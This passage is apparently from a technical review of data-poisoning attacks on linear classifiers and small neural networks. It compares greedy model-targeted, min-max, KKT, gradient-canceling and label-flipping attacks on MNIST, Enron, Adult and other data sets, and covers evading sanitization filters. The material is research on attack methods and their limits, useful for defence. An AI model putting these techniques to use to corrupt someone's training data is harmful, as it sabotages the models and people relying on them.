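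The guarantee comes from an averaging argument much like the one for the greedy attack. At θ_t, the expression in step 3 equals U(θ_t). For a fixed θ, the expression's average over all rounds is (1/N) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), the loss the victim will minimize. The average of U(θ_t) therefore exceeds the victim's final training loss by exactly the average regret. Since M lies between that training loss and the lowest U, a small average regret means no other attack could raise the training loss much further.

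A high training loss doesn't always mean a harmful model, though. In the averaging example, repeatedly adding the point of highest loss splits the poison between 1 and −1. With five points at each end, the total loss is 5, the highest that any attack with ten points can cause, but the mean and the loss on the clean data are both still 0. Ten points at 1 would produce a total loss of only 2.5 but would move the mean to 0.5. The certificate is correct here but loose, because it limits the average clean loss to 0.5 when no attacker can raise it above 0.125.

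### Min-max and greedy, line by line

| | Min-max attack (2017) | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's input | a poisoning ratio | a target model |
| Point added | highest loss under the current model | largest loss gap between the current model and the target |
| Model update | one gradient step | full retraining |
| Guarantee | a training loss close to the highest possible | a model close to the target |
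| Possible goals | higher overall error | anything a target model can represent |

Suya and colleagues borrowed the use of online learning from the min-max attack. The two attacks' rules would select the same point if the target model had the same loss everywhere. Otherwise, Suya and colleagues' rule avoids points that cancel each other, as in the averaging example, because it subtracts the target's loss.

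The model updates in the two attacks differ more than they appear to in the table. The gradient step in the min-max attack gives the newest point a weight of ρ, as if the attacker had put the whole budget on that point. Earlier points affect the model only through the steps already taken, so the current model differs from the one the victim would learn from the points found so far. The attacker also has to choose ρ before starting. The greedy attack avoids both problems by retraining in every round.

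### Adding a target to the min-max attack

A year later, the same three researchers added a target to the min-max attack in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They found that the original version had trouble at small budgets, for much the same reason as in the averaging example. It can pick points that the victim's model never fits. Those points keep the training loss high while the model still fits the clean data well, and a filter that discards high-loss points will catch them.

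They addressed this by considering only points on which the target's loss is at most a threshold τ. A point with high loss under the current model and low loss under the target pulls training toward the target. In a test on the Enron emails with 3% poison, the attack without this constraint raised the error from 3% to only 10.0% against a filter that discards high-loss points. With the constraint, it raised the error to at least 23.7% against each of five filters. In the same setting, the KKT attack reached 22.5%, and an improved gradient attack, which Koh and colleagues call the influence attack, reached 18.3%.

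The constrained rule is close to the greedy one. Suppose it picks a point z, and let z′ be any other point that meets the constraint. The current model's loss is at least as high on z as on z′, and the target's loss on z is at most τ, so the loss gap on z is at least the gap on z′ minus τ. Koh and colleagues used τ = 0.25, so each point's loss gap was within 0.25 of the largest gap available under the constraint. The constrained attack still takes gradient steps instead of retraining, and it has no proof of convergence to the target. But it is much closer to the greedy attack than the 2017 original is.

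### The comparison on MNIST 1–7

Suya and colleagues compared the greedy attack with four attacks that have no target model. One was the min-max attack, for which they cite the 2017 version. The other three were gradient attacks, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, by Koh and Liang, and by Demontis and colleagues. All of them tried to raise overall error on MNIST 1–7, where the clean SVM has a test accuracy of 98.9% and the clean logistic regression 99.1%. The table gives the test accuracy after poisoning, in percent:

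| Attack and learner | 5% poison | 15% poison | 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, SVM | 97.0 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, SVM | 98.7 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| Koh and Liang, SVM | 98.7 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Greedy, SVM | 96.2 | 88.6 | 84.3 |
| Demontis and colleagues, logistic regression | 98.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
| Greedy, logistic regression | 96.5 | 89.1 | 83.1 |

The greedy attack did the most damage at every budget. Its lead over the min-max attack grew from 0.8 percentage points at 5% poison to 8.6 at 30%. The gradient attacks were much weaker than both. With 5% poison, two of them lowered the SVM's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

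The min-max attack and Koh and Liang's attack normally avoid points that a filter would catch, which limits the damage they can do. To make the test fairer, Suya and colleagues removed that restriction and clipped every poison point to the valid pixel range. Clipping is necessary, but it may have weakened the min-max attack, because an attack that searches only within the valid range may find a better point than one that searches a different region and then clips the result.

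Two of the gradient attacks were also slow, so the experiment used 10 copies of each point from the attack on logistic regression and 100 copies of each point from the SVM attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. For logistic regression, using single copies instead changed the result by at most 0.3 percentage points at the two budgets checked. The same check was infeasible for the SVM attack. Both attacks also need validation data to compute their gradients, so the experiment computed them on 70% of the training set and used the other 30% for validation, while the victim trained on all of it.

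#### How much the target contributed

The greedy attack had an advantage that none of the others had. Suya and colleagues gave it a target with 15% error, made with their improved method, because they had found that targets with low clean loss and more error than the attacker needs often work best. The main experiments against the KKT attack used targets from the original method, and they include results at roughly similar budgets. Putting the two sets of SVM results together gives a rough idea of the target's contribution:

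| Poison | Min-max | Greedy, improved 15% target | Greedy, best original target at a nearby budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (650 points) | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.1 (695 points, 5% target) |
| 15% (1,951 points) | 93.9 | 88.6 | 92.1 (2,183 points, 10% target) |
| 30% (3,902 points) | 92.9 | 84.3 | 90.9 (3,275 points, 10% target) |

With the original targets, the greedy attack still leads, though only by about one or two percentage points, and in the middle row it used 12% more poison than the min-max attack. The improved target therefore accounts for most of the lead at 15% and 30% poison. A poor target would have reversed the result. When aimed at the original 15% target, the greedy attack had lowered accuracy only to 97.3% after about 3,700 poisoning points, whereas the min-max attack would have lowered it to close to 92.9% with the same number.

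The target also limits the damage. The improved 15% target has an accuracy of 84.5%, and in a separate experiment the greedy attack came within 0.1 of that target after 3,206 points. An attacker with 3,902 points would have some left over, so the greedy attack could probably lower accuracy below the 84.3% in the last row with that budget.

This comparison fairly tests which complete method does the most harm. It can't show whether the greedy rule finds better points than the min-max rule, because only the greedy attack had a target model. Comparing the rules themselves would have required giving the same target to the 2018 version of the min-max attack.

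### Label flipping

The greedy attack can also make another attack cheaper. Any attack that works, however wasteful, ends with a trained model, and the greedy attack can use that model as its target. Label flipping supplied the targets in the main experiments in this way. Suya and colleagues compared the number of points that each attack needed on MNIST 1–7:

| Aim | Label flipping | Greedy attack | Saving |
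|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error | 6,510 | 1,737 | 73% |
| 10% error | 8,648 | 5,458 | 37% |
| 15% error | 10,825 | 6,192 | 43% |

The savings are slightly generous, because the greedy attack stopped a little short of each target.

Label flipping is much stronger when the attacker wants errors on one group. In the version by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker takes random members of the group, gives them the wrong label and adds them to the training set. On Adult, Suya and colleagues ran the greedy attack until it misclassified everyone in the chosen low-income group, then gave label flipping the same number of points:

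| Learner and cluster | Points | Accuracy left by label flipping | Accuracy left by the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, cluster 0 | 1,252 | 31.4% | 0% |
| SVM, cluster 1 | 1,268 | 2.8% | 0% |
| SVM, cluster 2 | 1,179 | 15.5% | 0% |
| Logistic, cluster 0 | 1,575 | 15.9% | 0% |
| Logistic, cluster 1 | 1,336 | 14.0% | 0% |
| Logistic, cluster 2 | 1,649 | 19.1% | 0% |

The greedy attack scores zero by design because it ran until it succeeded. Label flipping still came fairly close in most cases without solving an optimization problem. Suya and colleagues give two reasons. The members of a small group resemble each other, so relabelling one strongly affects the others. Also, most features in the Adult dataset are binary, which leaves the greedy attack little room to find a more effective point than a real record.

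The choice of target mattered here too. No target can misclassify more than 100% of a group, so Suya and colleagues picked targets that misclassified the group more confidently, with a higher loss on its training records. With the ordinary target for cluster 0, the SVM was still 2.7% accurate on the group after about 1,490 poisoning points. The more extreme target reduced that accuracy to zero with 1,252 points.

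*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* tested attacks on groups at a much larger scale, using SVMs on Adult and on artificial data. In all 15,053 cases, the greedy attack produced the smallest successful poison set. The KKT attack ran only at five sizes below the greedy attack's number of points, so it could beat the greedy attack but not tie with it. Its targets included models induced by the greedy attack. The two-location result guarantees a solution for such a target at the greedy attack's full number of points, but not below it, so the KKT attack may have failed because no solution existed at the sizes tested.

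The study also computed the Theorem 2 lower bound for every target it tried. In most cases, the attack used only slightly more poisoning points than the smallest of these bounds. A better way of reaching the same targets could therefore save few points, and an attacker would gain more by considering a wider range of targets.

### Four attacks at small budgets

In their 2023 benchmark, Suya, Zhang and colleagues gave the other attacks better conditions. They compared the greedy attack with the influence attack, the KKT attack and, this time, a version of the min-max attack that takes a target model. They gave the greedy, KKT and min-max attacks targets from the improved method, with error rates from 5% to 70%, and scored each on the target that worked best for it. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the greedy attack, so they had no obvious reason to favour its rivals.

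On any one data set, the four attacks mostly did similar amounts of damage. The differences between data sets were far larger. The table gives the increase in an SVM's error from the best attack with 3% poison, in percentage points:

| Data set | Clean error (%) | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
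| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 |

The Dogfish figure accounts for both the training and test images, to allow for overfitting. The results for logistic regression follow the same pattern, from 1.8 percentage points on MNIST 1–7 to 33.1 on Enron.

This result is compatible with the greedy attack's large lead in the earlier comparison. That lead was only 0.8 percentage points at 5% poison and grew with the budget, and the benchmark stopped at 3%. The earlier min-max attack also had no target. On MNIST 1–7, the best attack in the benchmark reached 3.6% error with about 390 poison points. In the earlier comparison, with 650 points, the min-max attack reached only 3.0% and the greedy attack 3.8%. Trying many good targets thus made up for most of the effect of a 40% smaller budget.

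At small budgets, then, an attacker with a good set of targets loses little by choosing one of these attacks over another. It is still unclear whether the greedy attack has a real advantage at 15% or 30% poison, because neither study gave the min-max attack a target at those budgets. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests a direct attack at budgets of similar size, from 5% to 20% poison, on eight data sets with every feature between 0 and 1. The same setting would suit a comparison that gives the same target to every attack that can use one.

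The four attacks may score similarly because they are all close to the best possible, or because they share the same weaknesses. Suya, Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which by using the certificate from the min-max attack. With 3% poison, it gives an upper bound on the SVM's error of about 20.1% on MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% on Dogfish. The best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The certificate is loose partly because it bounds the hinge loss, which is often much larger than the error rate. It therefore doesn't rule out a much stronger attack on MNIST 1–7, though Suya, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the true limit is well below the certificate.

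### Why some data sets are easier to poison

A low clean error doesn't protect a data set. When Suya, Zhang and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the attacks did just as much damage as before.

Their explanation uses three quantities, all measured along the clean model's weight vector. The separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes. The spread is the standard deviation within the classes. The size is the width of the permitted region, and it limits how badly the clean model can misclassify a poison point. Dividing the separation by each of the other two makes data sets comparable:

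| Data set | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.65 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Dogfish | 5.14 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 6.6 |
| Enron | 1.18 | 0.01 | 31.9 |

(These figures leave out examples that the clean model already gets wrong, which matters mainly for Adult. With those examples included, Adult's separation is only 1.45 times its spread.)

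The reasoning is clearest in one dimension, where Suya, Zhang and colleagues worked out the best possible attack. They assume that each class follows a bell curve on a line, with the positive class on the right, and that poison points may lie anywhere between −u and u. To keep the problem manageable, they restrict the classifier to a threshold and a choice of which side is positive. The best attack then places every poison point at −u or u, with the wrong label. The greedy search finds the same kind of extreme points for SVMs.

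If the poison is strong enough, the classifier swaps its two sides and gets most of the clean data wrong. Otherwise, the threshold only shifts. A wider range makes a swap easier because each end point has a higher loss under the correct classifier. A larger separation makes a swap harder because the swapped classifier fits the clean data worse.

They also tested the effect of size on its own. In an experiment on MNIST 1–7, they left the clean images alone but let the pixels of poison images go up to c instead of 1:

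| Largest pixel value c | Separation ÷ size | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

The clean data, the learner and the 3% budget stayed the same, so the wider range must have caused the extra damage. Real images can't have such pixel values, but the test shows that an attack's apparent power depends strongly on the rules for poison points. Results from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies use the same data set.

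The evidence on separation is weaker. Suya, Zhang and colleagues replaced images far from the decision boundary with copies of images close to it, and the damage rose from 2.4 to as much as 8.1 percentage points. But this changed both ratios, so the test can't isolate the effect of separation. Across the data sets in the benchmark, the two ratios also tend to fall together.

### Filtering the training data

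A victim can make the permitted region smaller by discarding suspicious points before training. Suya and colleagues left such defences out of their 2021 experiments. Suya, Zhang and colleagues later tested a combination of two filters. The sphere filter discards points that are too far from the average of their class. The slab filter considers only the line between the two class averages and discards points that lie too far along it from their own class's average. The table shows the damage to an SVM, again in percentage points of error:

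| Data set and poison | Damage without filters | Damage with filters | Clean error without filters (%) | Clean error with filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Dogfish, 3% | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Enron, 3% | 31.9 | 25.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

(The benchmark's main results give 7.9 for Dogfish without filters.) The filters removed most of the damage on MNIST 1–7 and half of it on Dogfish, but slightly raised the clean error. They removed only a fifth on Enron, even though they shrank the permitted region and raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, nearly the same as on the filtered Dogfish data. Enron's classes still overlap heavily compared with their spread, which a filter can't change. The study gives no separate result for the greedy attack.

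Better features may reduce the damage from poisoning when filters don't. In the same study, linear classifiers learned to tell trucks from ships using features from neural networks. With better networks, the classes were further apart and the attacks did less damage.

The filters also have a weakness, because the victim has to compute the class averages from data that may already contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect by comparing an ideal filter, which uses the true averages, with a realistic one. Against the ideal filter, none of their attacks raised the SVM's error above 4% on MNIST 1–7 or Dogfish, even with 30% poison. The certificates guaranteed, approximately, that no attack could raise the error above 7% on MNIST 1–7 or 10% on Dogfish. Against the realistic filter, an attack with 30% poison raised the error to 40% on MNIST 1–7 and 22% on Dogfish, because the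 poison moved the class averages and the filter accepted points that it would otherwise have rejected. MNIST 1–7 remained safe with 5% poison or less.

The 40% error against a defended victim seems to contradict the comparison by Suya and colleagues, in which the min-max attack reached only 7.1% error with the same amount of poison and no filter. The most likely reason is that the later experiments required poisoning points to have valid pixel values, while the 2017 experiments on images did not.

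Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker who plans for filters can evade them even with little poison. They tested the sphere and slab filters and three others, which respectively discard points with high loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that don't fit the main patterns in the data. Each of the five filters discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacks used only points that some of the filters would accept, and evaded the others by concentrating the poison in a few locations. With 3% poison, they raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24%, and on the IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

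The greedy attacker could likewise search only among points that pass the filters. With an SVM and a fixed sphere and slab, each of the four cases in the search remains a convex problem, so the attack can still find the best point exactly. It should also do fairly well against a filter that discards high-loss points, because it favours points that the target fits well. Finding a target would be harder. The usual method adds relabelled training points, many of which lie near the average of the opposite class, where these filters would discard them. An attacker who has to get past the filters may therefore be unable to reach the resulting target. Koh and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own targets.

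If the filter depends on the poisoned data, the permitted region changes during the attack. The proofs for both the greedy and the min-max attack assume a fixed region, so neither covers this case. At small budgets the region may not move much. On Enron with 3% poison, Koh and colleagues found that updating the filter during an influence attack raised the error by only a few percentage points compared with computing the filter once from the clean data. On MNIST 1–7 with 30% poison, the error rose by 7.5 percentage points with updating and by 1.1 without it.

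## What is gained by not solving the two-level problem

The gradient attacks in these comparisons work on the two-level problem directly, while the min-max, KKT and greedy attacks avoid it. Avoiding it could reduce computing time, reduce the number of poison points needed, or bring the attacker closer to the best possible attack. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

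### Where the difficulty goes

Write n(θ) for the fewest permitted poison points that make training produce the model θ. An attacker with a budget of T points wants to

choose a model θ to maximize A(θ), subject to n(θ) ≤ T

The attacker still faces a two-level problem, but now chooses a target model θ instead of a data set. The greedy attack handles the constraint for one target model at a time. Each round solves two ordinary problems, training on fixed data and then searching for a point while the trained and target models stay fixed. Neither requires the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the data. However, a perfect method for choosing θ would come close to solving the original problem.

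Choosing a target is easy in the averaging example. With k poisoning points between −1 and 1, the attacker can produce any mean from −k/(10 + k) to k/(10 + k), and the loss on the clean zeros is highest at the two ends, so the best target for ten poisoning points is 0.5 or −0.5. For an SVM trained on images, the set of models that T points can reach has no such simple description. The convergence theorem doesn't cover how to choose a target, and Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the number of poisoning points needed only after the attacker has picked one.

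Lu, Kamath and Yu, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, want a target that does a lot of damage and that poisoning can reach. They call earlier ways of making targets, such as label flipping, rudimentary. Their own method changes a trained model's weights directly to raise its loss, and caps the relative size of the change. A looser cap gives a more harmful target but also a higher threshold τ, so the attacker has to balance the two.

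The choice of target model can matter a great deal. When Lu, Kamath and Yu halved the weights of their logistic regression target on the ten MNIST digits, the same attack, gradient canceling with 3% poison, lowered the victim's accuracy by 44.1 percentage points instead of 23.0. The poison images in this test could have pixel values outside the valid range.

Trying ten candidate targets also takes ten runs of the greedy attack, so the computing time for one run understates the time needed for a good attack.

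### Computing time

Solving the two-level problem can be slow. When Suya and colleagues ran the SVM gradient attack of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on MNIST 1–7, it took three days, even though they used 100 copies of every point it produced. The largest budget was 3,902 points, so the attack had to find only about 40 distinct points, or 67 if it started afresh for each of the three budgets. It therefore took one to two hours per distinct point.

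The greedy attack needs 3,902 rounds for the same budget, so each round would have to take over a minute for the attack to last three days. Training a linear SVM on a data set of this size normally takes seconds, so the greedy attack was probably much faster. The main reason is that it retrains once per point instead of after every small change to a point. But Suya and colleagues don't report the greedy attack's running time.

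#### The cost of retraining

Lu, Kamath and Yu describe the greedy attack as "rather costly" because it still needs one training run per point. To reach the SVM target with 10% error on MNIST 1–7, the attack trained 5,458 models on a growing data set. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, that is as much work as training on the clean data about 6,600 times.

Suya and colleagues anticipated the objection and offered two remedies. The first is to add several copies of the best point in each round. On MNIST 1–7, adding two copies per round roughly halved the running time, and the attack's success fell by at most 0.7% with the same number of poison points. Their main experiments added one copy per round to keep the results easy to interpret.

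Adding several copies of a point in each round does little harm here because one point barely changes the model. With C_R = 0.09, the bounds from the convergence proof imply that a new point moves the weights by at most 0.024 on this data set, so a point that is best in one round is often nearly best in the next. The proof also still holds with c copies per round. For the same number of points, the regret bound becomes c times as large and Δ, the target's initial deficit on the clean data, stays the same, so the convergence rate is still log T / T.

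Adding several copies of a point per round makes the attack overshoot near the target. In the averaging example with a target of 0.5, an attack that adds three copies per round reaches 0.474 after nine points and 0.545 after twelve, and the maximum loss gap rises from 0.014 to 0.069. Adding one copy per round reaches the target exactly at the tenth point. An attacker could switch to single copies for the last few rounds.

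The second remedy is to replace retraining with online gradient descent, taking one small step per new point. Suya and colleagues point out that this has the same asymptotic performance as solving the training problem exactly, but they report no experiment with it. They also leave open whether the result carries over to the victim's model, since the theory of online learning covers the attacker's rough running model, while the victim will train in full on all the points.

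A short argument, which is not in the paper, settles the question for attainable targets. Let θ_atk be the model the victim gets from full training on the clean set and all T poison points. The running model's excess loss over the target is never negative in any poison round. If its regret is at most α(T), the target's total loss can therefore exceed the victim's by at most α(T) + Δ. With the penalty ½‖θ‖², strong convexity then gives

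‖θ_atk − θ_p‖ ≤ √(2(α(T) + Δ) / (C_R(N + T)))

With suitable step sizes, the regret of online gradient descent also grows only like log T, so the victim's model approaches the target even if the attacker never retrains. The bound covers the final model, not just the best one along the way, though at a slower rate than the original theorem. In the averaging example, the gradient steps match retraining exactly, because a step of size 1/(N + j) on the jth poison point gives the same result as recomputing the mean with that point included.

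In the version that needs less computation, the attacker no longer knows what model the victim would get at any given moment, so they must occasionally do a full training run to check whether the attack has succeeded. The argument also relies on the attacker finding the best point for the running model every time.

Lu, Kamath and Yu avoid retraining in another way. Gradient canceling computes the clean data's gradient at the target once, then adjusts all the poison points together until their gradients cancel it. With the 1,000 passes they used, it would need about 2.1 million gradient evaluations for the 2,113 points that the greedy attack used against logistic regression on MNIST 1–7 (10% error). The greedy attack needs almost 30 million if each retraining makes just one pass over the data, and it also has to search for the points. These figures are calculated operation counts, not measurements.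 Gradient canceling also has to start again for each new budget, like the KKT attack it refines.

None of these papers compares the running times of the greedy attack and a competing attack on the same machine. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* covered 2,736 cases on Adult alone, which is indirect evidence that the greedy attack's running time is manageable on small data sets.

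#### A shortcut without any target

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether poisoning a linear classifier requires two-level optimization. Their attack has no target model and never trains the victim. It looks for a point in the region where one class is densest and labels it as the other class. It estimates the density from a separate sample by placing a smooth bump on each example of the class, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's training data.

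Each poison point is a weighted combination of a few randomly chosen examples, and the attack adjusts only the weights. This reduces the number of values to optimize from 784 to 15 for an MNIST image, and from 3,072 to 30 for a colour photograph from CIFAR-10.

Cinà and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of digits, with 400 training images each, and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300 each. The rivals were the gradient attack of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for SVMs and that of Demontis and colleagues for logistic regression. The table gives the time to produce 100 poison points on MNIST and 75 on CIFAR-10, a poisoning ratio of 25%:

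| Data and learner | Gradient attack (seconds) | Density attack (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVM | 123–168 | 11 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 261–460 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, SVM | 40–116 | 6–7 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 | 7–9 |

The ranges cover both pairs of classes and two strengths of regularization. In the slowest case, the gradient attack took almost five hours and the density attack seven seconds. An exact gradient attack has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per weight, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of weights. Going from 784 features to 3,072 should make it about 60 times slower. The gradient attack on logistic regression became just over 60 times slower with the stronger regularization, but only about 15 times slower with the weaker.

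The density attack did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the regularization was weak. But the gradient attacks are a fairly weak comparison, since in the larger comparison on MNIST 1–7, the same two did far less damage than the greedy attack (though with copied points). Cinà and colleagues showed that an attacker can match a gradient attack in a small fraction of the time, but they did not test the greedy attack, so their result doesn't show that the density attack matches the strongest attacks.

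#### When the direct problem is fast

Working on the two-level problem directly is not always slow. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt replaced the victim's training with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero, then used Ipopt, a standard solver for smooth optimization, on the whole problem. Unlike the KKT attack, theirs treats the model as an unknown too, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target model. Ipopt searches for a good local solution and doesn't guarantee the best one.

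On seven of the eight data sets, five runs from random starting points took less than a second in total on average. The eighth, the Spambase emails, took between 8 and 68 seconds depending on the budget. The attacks also lowered accuracy, by 29 percentage points with 20% poison on a set of genuine and forged banknotes, and by 26 points with 5% poison on Spambase.

These problems are small, however. Spambase had 1,380 training emails and at most 276 poison emails with 57 features each, or about 16,000 unknown feature values. An attack on MNIST 1–7 with 30% poison has over three million. The greedy attack solves for at most 784 at once, so its advantage in computing time probably lies in large problems. On small ones, an attacker with a good solver may have no reason to avoid the two-level problem.

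### Number of poison points

By definition, an exact solution of the two-level problem would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same number of points. So when a target-based attack needs fewer points than a direct one, the direct attack must have found a poor solution or had some other disadvantage.

This happens in practice. The greedy attack's lead over the gradient attacks on MNIST 1–7 is one case, and Lu, Kamath and Yu provide another. They compared gradient canceling with their own earlier attack, from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, which works on the two-level problem directly. The table shows how far each lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits, in percentage points, with gradient canceling restricted to the pixel range of the clean images:

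| Poisoning ratio | Two-level attack | Gradient canceling |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 26.8 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 29.0 |

Gradient canceling did more damage with 3% poison than the two-level attack did with as many poison points as clean ones. Gradient canceling is not the greedy attack, so the result supports fixing a target first but doesn't support any particular way of finding the poison points. Some of the damage was also due to the target, which on its own had lowered accuracy by 71 points.

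The lower bounds from Theorem 2 support only the narrower claim that, on Adult, the greedy attack used few unnecessary poisoning points to produce its particular models.

### Distance from the best possible attack

To measure how far an attack falls short of the best one, we need to know how much damage the best attack does, or at least an upper limit on it. The convergence theorem gives neither because, as Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt point out, it concerns reaching a target as the budget grows, while the best attack is the one that does the most damage at a fixed budget. The min-max certificate gives an upper limit, but a loose one.

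Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt tried to get tighter limits by rewriting the two-level problem without any approximation. Their victim minimizes the total logistic loss plus λ‖θ‖². Write the loss on a point as φ(u) = log(1 + exp(u)), where u = −y⟨θ, x⟩. The slope of φ is an S-shaped function of u, which is awkward for a solver, so they introduce a separate unknown a, between 0 and 1, to stand for the slope at each point. For any a and u,

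φ(u) + φ*(a) − a·u ≥ 0, where φ*(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a)

and the left side is zero only when a really is the slope. At the trained model the total gradient is zero, which implies that the products a·u add up to −2λ‖θ‖². Adding the inequality over all points, clean and poison, therefore gives

∑ [φ(u) + φ*(a)] + 2λ‖θ‖² ≥ 0

If the same sum is also required to be at most zero, every term in the original inequality must be exactly zero, so every a takes its correct value. This single convex constraint replaces all the S-shaped functions.

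The poison features x are unknown too, and the gradient condition contains the products a·x. Treating each product as a new unknown h makes that condition linear. One equation per poison point, a·u = −y⟨θ, h⟩, still multiplies unknowns together. The solver SCIP handles these equations by splitting the ranges of the unknowns into smaller and smaller boxes and computing an upper limit on the damage within each box. If the largest of these limits equals the damage of the best attack found so far, that attack is optimal.

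This never happened. The experiments covered eight data sets, four budgets from 5% to 20%, and four versions of the problem, making 128 runs of up to an hour each. All of them ran out of time. But the limits from the new formulation were often much tighter, as these results for 5% poison show. The last two columns give the most by which the best possible attack could exceed the best one found, measured by the loss on the clean training data:

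| Data set | Loss from best attack found | Direct formulation | New formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 45.6 | 227% | 62% |
| Banknote | 210.0 | 43% | 18% |
| Spambase | 913.0 | 10% | 6% |
| Smarket (stock market) | 262.0 | 4% | 4% |

The direct formulation did worse than it appears to in the table. Its limits were never better than the one a simple formula gives without any search, so the table shows the formula's limit instead. Across all data sets and budgets, the new formulation left gaps of 4% to 78%.

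The limit may be too high, so a gap of 62% doesn't mean that an attack 62% stronger exists. On Spambase, the local solver's attacks reached an average loss of about 908 with 5% poison and 998 with 20%, over five random splits of the data. An hour of global search on one of those splits reached 913 and 999. The local solver's quick attacks may therefore be close to optimal there, at least as measured by loss. Higher loss doesn't always mean more errors, though. Between 5% and 20% poison, the loss kept rising while the test accuracy hardly changed.

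Exact solutions are still limited to very small problems. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt note that earlier work on ridge regression could solve only toy examples to proven optimality. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) finds the worst possible attack exactly for small linear models, but its attacker alters or replaces training examples instead of adding new ones.

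None of this work compares the greedy attack with such limits. The eight data sets would be a good place to do so, because an upper limit applies to every attack that follows the same rules. The comparison would have to account for two differences in the rules. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt fix the labels in advance, half in each class, while the greedy attack chooses its own labels and might therefore exceed their limit. Their victim's penalty also stays constant as the training set grows, whereas the greedy attack's convergence proof relies on a penalty that grows with the number of examples.

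## What happens with neural networks

The greedy attack's guarantee depends on convex training, so it doesn't cover neural networks. A network passes its input through several layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function between layers, and its loss is not a convex function of the weights. Suya and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they tried the attack on small networks out of curiosity and reported the results in an appendix.

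### Where the proof breaks

The proof treats retraining as follow-the-leader, so the retrained model in each round must have the lowest total loss on all the points so far. Network training doesn't guarantee this. It starts from random weights, repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, and may stop far from the best model. Different starting weights or a different order of examples can lead to a different model. The regret bound therefore doesn't apply to the networks the attacker trains.

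Even a perfect training method wouldn't fully repair the proof, because it also relies on strong convexity to keep one new point from moving the model far. Without strong convexity, two very different networks can have almost the same total loss, and a single added point can determine which has the lower loss.

The rest of the argument applies better to neural networks. If the retrained networks happened to have low regret, an attack on an unregularized network would still approach its target.

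Theorem 2 also fails, because its lower bound assumes that training never returns a model when a better one exists. An attacker might therefore produce a target network with fewer poisoning points than the bound. The worst change for the attacker, though, is that they can no longer find out which model the victim will get by training on the poisoned data themselves first.

### Tests on a small network

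Suya and colleagues attacked a three-layer network trained on MNIST 1–7, aiming to make it classify 1s as 7s. They used random label flipping as the comparison because the neural-network attacks with public code all targeted single images.

Chance had a large effect on the first results. With label flipping at a poisoning ratio of 0.5, the error on 1s varied widely between runs, even when the batch size and starting weights were the same. To remove this variation, later experiments put the whole training set in one batch and gave the target and every retrained model the same starting weights.

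The direct version of the greedy attack still failed. The maximum loss gap dropped sharply in the first few rounds and seemed to converge, but accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2 percentage points, even at a poisoning ratio of 0.55. Suya and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect a mismatch between the attacker's goal and the loss function.

They then restricted the search to real images. They split the data into halves with the same mix of digits, used one as the clean set, and took the candidate poison points from the other. Each candidate was a mislabelled image from the attacked class. (The paper's own example has the digits the other way round, with 7s labelled as 1s.) In each round, the attack added the candidate with the largest loss gap.

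With this version, the loss gap and the distance between the weights both fell smoothly to zero, and the attack beat label flipping by a wide margin. Adding ten copies per round worked about as well as adding one and cut the running time by nearly 90%.

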